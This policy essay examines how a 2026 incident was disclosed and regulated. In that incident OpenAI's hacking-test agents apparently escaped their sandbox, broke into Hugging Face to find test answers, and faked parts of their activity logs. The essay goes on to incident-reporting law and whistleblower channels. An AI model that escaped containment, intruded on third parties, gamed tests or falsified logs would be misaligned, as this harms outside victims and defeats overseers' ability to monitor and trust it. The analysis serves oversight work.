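Tests for dangerous abilities can themselves cause accidents. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had reduced their usual refusals to measure this accurately. The models ran as agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Some of them left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, apparently to find the answers to the test.

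### Who learned of the break-in, and from whom

Almost everyone outside the two companies who knew about the break-in learned of it because one of the companies chose to disclose it. Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) gives most of the July dates. OpenAI described the earlier warnings in an August technical report, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarizes.

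| Date in 2026 | Who learned what | From whom | Legal duty to tell them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team: agents were reaching the internet without permission | Its own observations | – |
| June 27 | OpenAI's on-call staff: there was suspicious activity on the network | A monitoring tool | – |
| July 11–13 | Hugging Face: an intruder was in its systems | Its own security team | – |
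| July 16 | The public: an AI agent had hacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face | None known |
| July 18–19 | OpenAI: its own agents were responsible | Its logs | – |
| By about July 20 | The FBI: someone had hacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face | None known |
| About July 20 | Hugging Face: the agents were OpenAI's | OpenAI | None known |
| July 21 | The public: the agents were OpenAI's | OpenAI | Disputed in Europe |

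The staff who saw the June alert decided the test could continue. OpenAI has since conceded that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. Diane Vaughan, who studied the Challenger launch, called this kind of drift the "normalization of deviance", in which people come to accept a warning sign because nothing bad followed the last one. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI companies are especially prone to it because competition puts the burden of proof on whoever urges caution.

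OpenAI (2026) wrote on July 21 that its security team had discovered the activity internally. Reuters' sources said staff found the evidence only after Hugging Face had announced the hack. Both statements can be true, but OpenAI's leaves out the victim's part in the discovery. OpenAI told Reuters that the story contained several inaccuracies but did not specify them.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted other companies to look for similar incidents. An Anthropic manager told California lawmakers on August 10 that the company had searched 141,000 of its test logs and found three cases in which its models had entered real organizations' systems (transcript in CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). Meta also reported a similar incident. A confidential report to a regulator would not have prompted Anthropic's search unless the regulator had passed the warning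 on.

A company that discloses voluntarily also decides what to leave out. OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate its agents' behavior. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, they could study only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, and they agreed not to examine OpenAI's safeguards or its response. Reuters later linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which the company had not disclosed.

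### Why California received no report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Developers of frontier models must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or sooner if people are in imminent danger. The law recognizes four kinds:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
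- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm. The law sets the level at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to produce such behavior.

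Jonathan Snow, an official at the emergency office, told the August hearing that OpenAI's incident did not meet the threshold and that the state knew about it only because the company had disclosed it publicly. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* adds that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

That exclusion may not cover this case, because OpenAI designed its test to draw out hacking, not deception of OpenAI. METR found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks like the fourth kind of incident. The state would still have had to show a materially higher catastrophic risk, which is difficult when the break-in injured no one.

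Even a reportable incident would have stayed mostly confidential. SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public records law, and the emergency office publishes only an anonymized annual summary, as *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* explains. The office can also share reports with the federal government, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Snow works in the emergency office's Homeland Security division, which runs the reporting portal and cooperates with the FBI. Information can therefore pass from an AI company to security agencies more easily than to other AI companies.

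Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that the companies' voluntary accounts were probably more helpful than anything SB 53 would produce. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, believes his earlier bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident. That bill would also have required annual outside audits. OpenAI opposed it, but after the break-in asked the state to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, likewise says California must make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

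### The European Commission's questions

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A code of practice that OpenAI and Anthropic signed adds deadlines, including five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after the developer learns that its model was involved. For OpenAI that would have been about July 24.

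By August 1 the Commission was discussing the incidents with both companies, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). The next day the Commission gained the power to fine developers of such models. In October Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office had formally requested information from both companies because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the questions concerned security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models (Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026)). In early December the Commission was assessing the replies and could open formal investigations that month, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic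 replies as probes loom* (2026).

Lawyers disagree about whether the act applies (Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). It exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. One of the two models involved was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI says this prototype was the main driver of the break-in, which helps the company's case. But the other was GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, and the exemption may not cover tests of a product already on sale.

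The exemption is meant to let researchers experiment without a regulator's supervision, which makes sense while the experiment stays in the laboratory. This incident, however, involved Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part in an experiment. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. An accident involving only an unreleased model would be a much harder case for the Commission, although such models are often the most capable ones a company has.

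### The same accident in a classified system

If the agents had been running on a classified Pentagon network, EU and California authorities would probably have received no report. The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whether a government or a company runs them. California's SB 53 excludes lawful activity of the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk.

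The Pentagon might receive an incident report. Its contractors must report within 72 hours when a cyber incident affects systems on which they hold protected defense information, and companies cleared to handle classified material must report threats to it. But a company can report only what it knows, and Anthropic, for example, cannot see the monitoring scores from Claude Gov. If the customer were an intelligence agency, it would have to tell the congressional intelligence committees about any "significant intelligence failure", but it would first have to decide that a runaway test was one.

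The most likely result is a classified report to the customer, and perhaps to a few members of Congress. Classified networks are usually cut off from the internet, so the agents would be less likely to reach a company like Hugging Face. This would limit the damage, but it would also remove the outside victim. In July, that victim noticed the intrusion, called the FBI and told the public before OpenAI knew what had happened. Without one, Anthropic would have had no reason to search its logs.

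### Why pilots report to NASA

American aviation built its reporting system after an accident that a shared warning might have prevented. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and barely missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

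The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator, started a reporting program in 1975. Pilots distrusted it because the FAA could suspend their licenses. In 1976, NASA took over receiving the reports, which pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can send. NASA's analysts may call the sender for details. They then remove the names, return proof of filing to the sender, and publish alerts and a searchable database.

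A pilot who breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty if the violation was unintentional, caused no accident and involved no crime, and if the FAA has not found the pilot in violation within the past five years. Pilots know these conditions before they report.

Barkett and colleagues propose an anonymous, no-fault system of this kind for AI. They also want an AI equivalent of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes independently of the FAA and the airlines and publishes its findings in full. Such a board would not have had to accept the limits OpenAI set for METR and Redwood. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), had already recommended a system for reporting harm from AI models in use.

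SB 53 already partly separates the two roles, because the emergency office receives reports and the attorney general seeks penalties. But the office may pass reports to the attorney general, and the law does not guarantee leniency to a company that reports its own mistake.

Anonymity would be harder to provide at AI companies than in aviation. Thousands of pilots fly the same routes, but only a few companies build frontier models. Anyone reading in July about an escape from a hacking test could have guessed the company, and colleagues could probably have guessed the engineer. An AI version of NASA's office might have to hold reports for several months and combine them before publishing. It would still need a way to warn other developers immediately about a fault they might share.

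### From exit agreements to public resignations

OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused in 2024, with nearly $2 million at stake. OpenAI backed down after journalists reported the practice.

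In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, while many of the risks that worried them involved nothing illegal. They asked companies to give up non-disparagement agreements, to set up anonymous channels for raising concerns with boards, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish employees who go public after those channels fail.

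SB 53 requires large developers to have an anonymous internal reporting channel and to give the person who reported a monthly update. The law forbids retaliation against covered employees who tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act. Covered employees are only those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who runs a model's training might see a danger first and have no protection. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, amendments removed contractors. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that critics think these late changes weakened the law.

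Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would go further by covering staff who warn of a "substantial and specific" danger to national security or to the public's health or safety, even if no one has broken a law. The bill stalled, and in June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defense bill. The amendment also covers contractors. Sayidali and colleagues write that it is unclear whether any present law would have protected an employee who warned the government before the July accident that the test was dangerous.

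Some employees have resigned to speak out. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly (Center for AI Safety, September 2026, "AISN #81"). By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary (Digital Market Reports, October 2026, "OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...").

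Both resignations drew attention to AI risk. But people who leave lose access to new evidence, and confidentiality agreements usually stop them from publishing the evidence they have seen. The public therefore has to judge a former insider's conclusion largely by that person's reputation.

### What cleared employees may do

An employee of a defense contractor may report a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" to a member of Congress, an inspector general, the Justice Department or certain other officials. Inspectors general are watchdogs inside federal agencies who can demand documents. If the employer retaliates, the Pentagon's inspector general investigates, and the employee can eventually sue. Grassley wants to apply the same reporting standard, which is broader than SB 53's, to AI companies. These contractor protections might even help uncleared staff at a company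 with Pentagon contracts, though it is uncertain how far they cover dangers unrelated to those contracts.

Intelligence contractors have separate rules, which the executive branch largely enforces itself. They can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The agency's head then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. An urgent concern can be a serious problem or a violation of law, but not a difference of opinion about public policy. If a contractor argues that a model is not safe enough, the agency could easily call that a difference of opinion.

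None of these laws allows anyone to give classified information to the press. The Espionage Act punishes unauthorized disclosure of national defense information with up to ten years in prison, and courts have not accepted the public interest as a defense. In 2018 a court sentenced Reality Winner, an NSA contractor, to more than five years for sending one classified report to a news site.

Many people with access to intelligence also agree to submit their writing for prepublication review for the rest of their lives. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court made a former CIA officer hand over the profits from a book he had published without review, although the government conceded for the purposes of the case that the book contained nothing classified. The government has kept its lifelong agreement for decades with the Court's approval, whereas OpenAI withdrew its own after a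 few days of bad publicity.

### One concern, two employees

Two engineers at the same AI company might both notice that agents keep leaving their test environments. One engineer works on the commercial model and has no clearance, while the other works on a version for a classified Pentagon system.

The uncleared engineer can use the company's anonymous channel and discuss the problem with almost any colleague. If the company does nothing, the engineer can go to California's attorney general. A claim that the escapes endanger the public may fail, because a break-in at another company falls far below SB 53's threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It would be safer to report that the company is breaking its own published safety framework, which SB 53 forbids. SB 53 protects neither report if the engineer's job does not include managing these risks. The engineer could be fired and sued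 for talking to a journalist, but would not ordinarily go to prison.

The cleared engineer can report a danger, even one that is not catastrophic, to a manager with the right clearance and a need to know, the Pentagon's inspector general, or members of Congress and staff who may receive the information. But most of the company's safety team may not hear the details, even if they are the ones who could fix the model, and the engineer cannot show the evidence to an ordinary lawyer.

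The Pentagon can also suspend the engineer's clearance. Doing so in retaliation is illegal, but the remedy is an appeal within the executive branch, because the Supreme Court's *Egan* decision prevents other reviewers from considering the merits of the suspension. If no one acts, the engineer can resign but cannot explain why in detail.

On paper, the cleared engineer is better protected when reporting this danger to officials, but the uncleared engineer can tell more people and can do more if the first few ignore the warning.

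### What happened to thirty whistleblowers

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, looked at how people have used such channels. They took a random sample from public lists of notable whistleblowers, kept by the Government Accountability Project and Wikipedia, and researched each case for between 90 minutes and three hours. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. Intelligence was the most common industry, with a fifth of the cases, and the NSA appears three times.

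Of the 30 whistleblowers, at least 87 percent seemed to have a moral motive, and more than 90 percent were insiders. Half made their first report inside their organization, but more than 80 percent made their last report outside it. Between 57 and 67 percent suffered retaliation, and four received death threats. Only 13 percent reported anonymously.

The sample contains only people whose reports succeeded and became famous, which probably makes anonymous reporting look rarer than it is. It also leaves out people who gave up after an internal complaint and those whose complaint quietly solved the problem. Six intelligence cases are too few to tell whether secrecy makes retaliation worse. The finding that people report internally before they report externally is better supported, because another study that did not rely on famous cases found the same pattern. The law limits how far employees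 with security clearances can follow this pattern.

Beri and Baker recommend an AI whistleblower office that accepts anonymous reports, protects and advises the people who make them, and pays them a share of any fine. American financial regulators pay 10 to 30 percent. The largest penalty for a violation under SB 53 is $1 million, so at those rates a whistleblower would receive at most $300,000, far less than the equity Kokotajlo put at risk. The EU's act allows fines of up to 3 percent of a company's yearly sales, so a share of a large company's fine could be worth much more.

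### Dissent inside a government project

If the government took over frontier AI development, most of the staff would presumably need clearances. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) plans for such a takeover without endorsing it. Under this plan, technical staff would report dangerous capabilities on a fixed schedule, after each large increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed an ability on a predetermined list. They could also trigger an emergency pause.

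A dissent channel would have to resolve complaints, not merely record them, and a surrogate would argue the case so that the dissenter could remain anonymous. Hastings-Woodhouse also suggests protecting whistleblowers who reasonably believe that their disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. A board of technical experts, authorized by Congress, could refuse permission to train a new model.

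The State Department has had a dissent channel since 1971. In July 2021, about two dozen officials at the embassy in Kabul used it to warn that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops left. The secretary of state read the cable, and the department says it acted on some of the advice. Kabul fell a month later. The channel delivered an accurate warning quickly to the right person, but it gave the officials no power over the decision. The board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes would supply some of that power if the project's leaders could not appoint or dismiss its members.

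The surrogate is a weaker safeguard. If only three people ran the test that alarmed the dissenter, the project's leaders would know whom to suspect. Barkett and colleagues suggest a rule that does not depend on anonymity. Managers would have to answer every safety objection in writing, and each objection would go to someone outside the chain of command that is under pressure to deliver.

### When secret channels work better

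Secret channels have advantages. An inspector general can read classified evidence that a journalist would see only in fragments, and can order an agency to produce more. A public warning about a security flaw may help attackers exploit the flaw before anyone has fixed it. The armed services run safety investigations of aircraft accidents separately from disciplinary ones and promise witnesses confidentiality, because pilots are more candid when their commanders cannot use their words against them. NASA's reporting system also relies on confidentiality.

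NASA keeps secret who filed an incident report but publishes what went wrong. Classification can do the reverse, since a whistleblower's superiors may know who complained while other people exposed to the same danger learn nothing. A secret channel is enough when the person who receives the report can fix the problem alone, but not when strangers need the warning, as the hospitals in Sverdlovsk did.

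A reporting channel also depends on the independence of the person who receives the report, and the Soviet defectors could find no such person in their own government. In 2019 the inspector general for the American intelligence agencies judged a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine credible and urgent. On the Justice Department's advice, the acting director of national intelligence did not send it to Congress within the required seven days. The inspector general told the intelligence committees that a complaint existed, and they received it within weeks. The channel worked because one official was willing to contradict a superior. Inspectors general serve at some risk, however. In January 2025 Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others.

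Thomas Drake, a senior NSA official, took concerns about waste and surveillance to superiors, the Pentagon's inspector general and congressional staff before speaking to a reporter. Prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act in 2010. The case collapsed the next year and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor, but he had already lost his career. Colleagues who saw this had good reason to doubt that official channels were safe.

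A better arrangement for reporting a danger in a classified AI system would let an inspector general receive the full report in secret and require the agency to send developers an unclassified description of the fault by a fixed date. OpenAI did something similar in July, when it told the public that its agents had escaped and privately gave the software's maker the technical details needed to fix the flaw.
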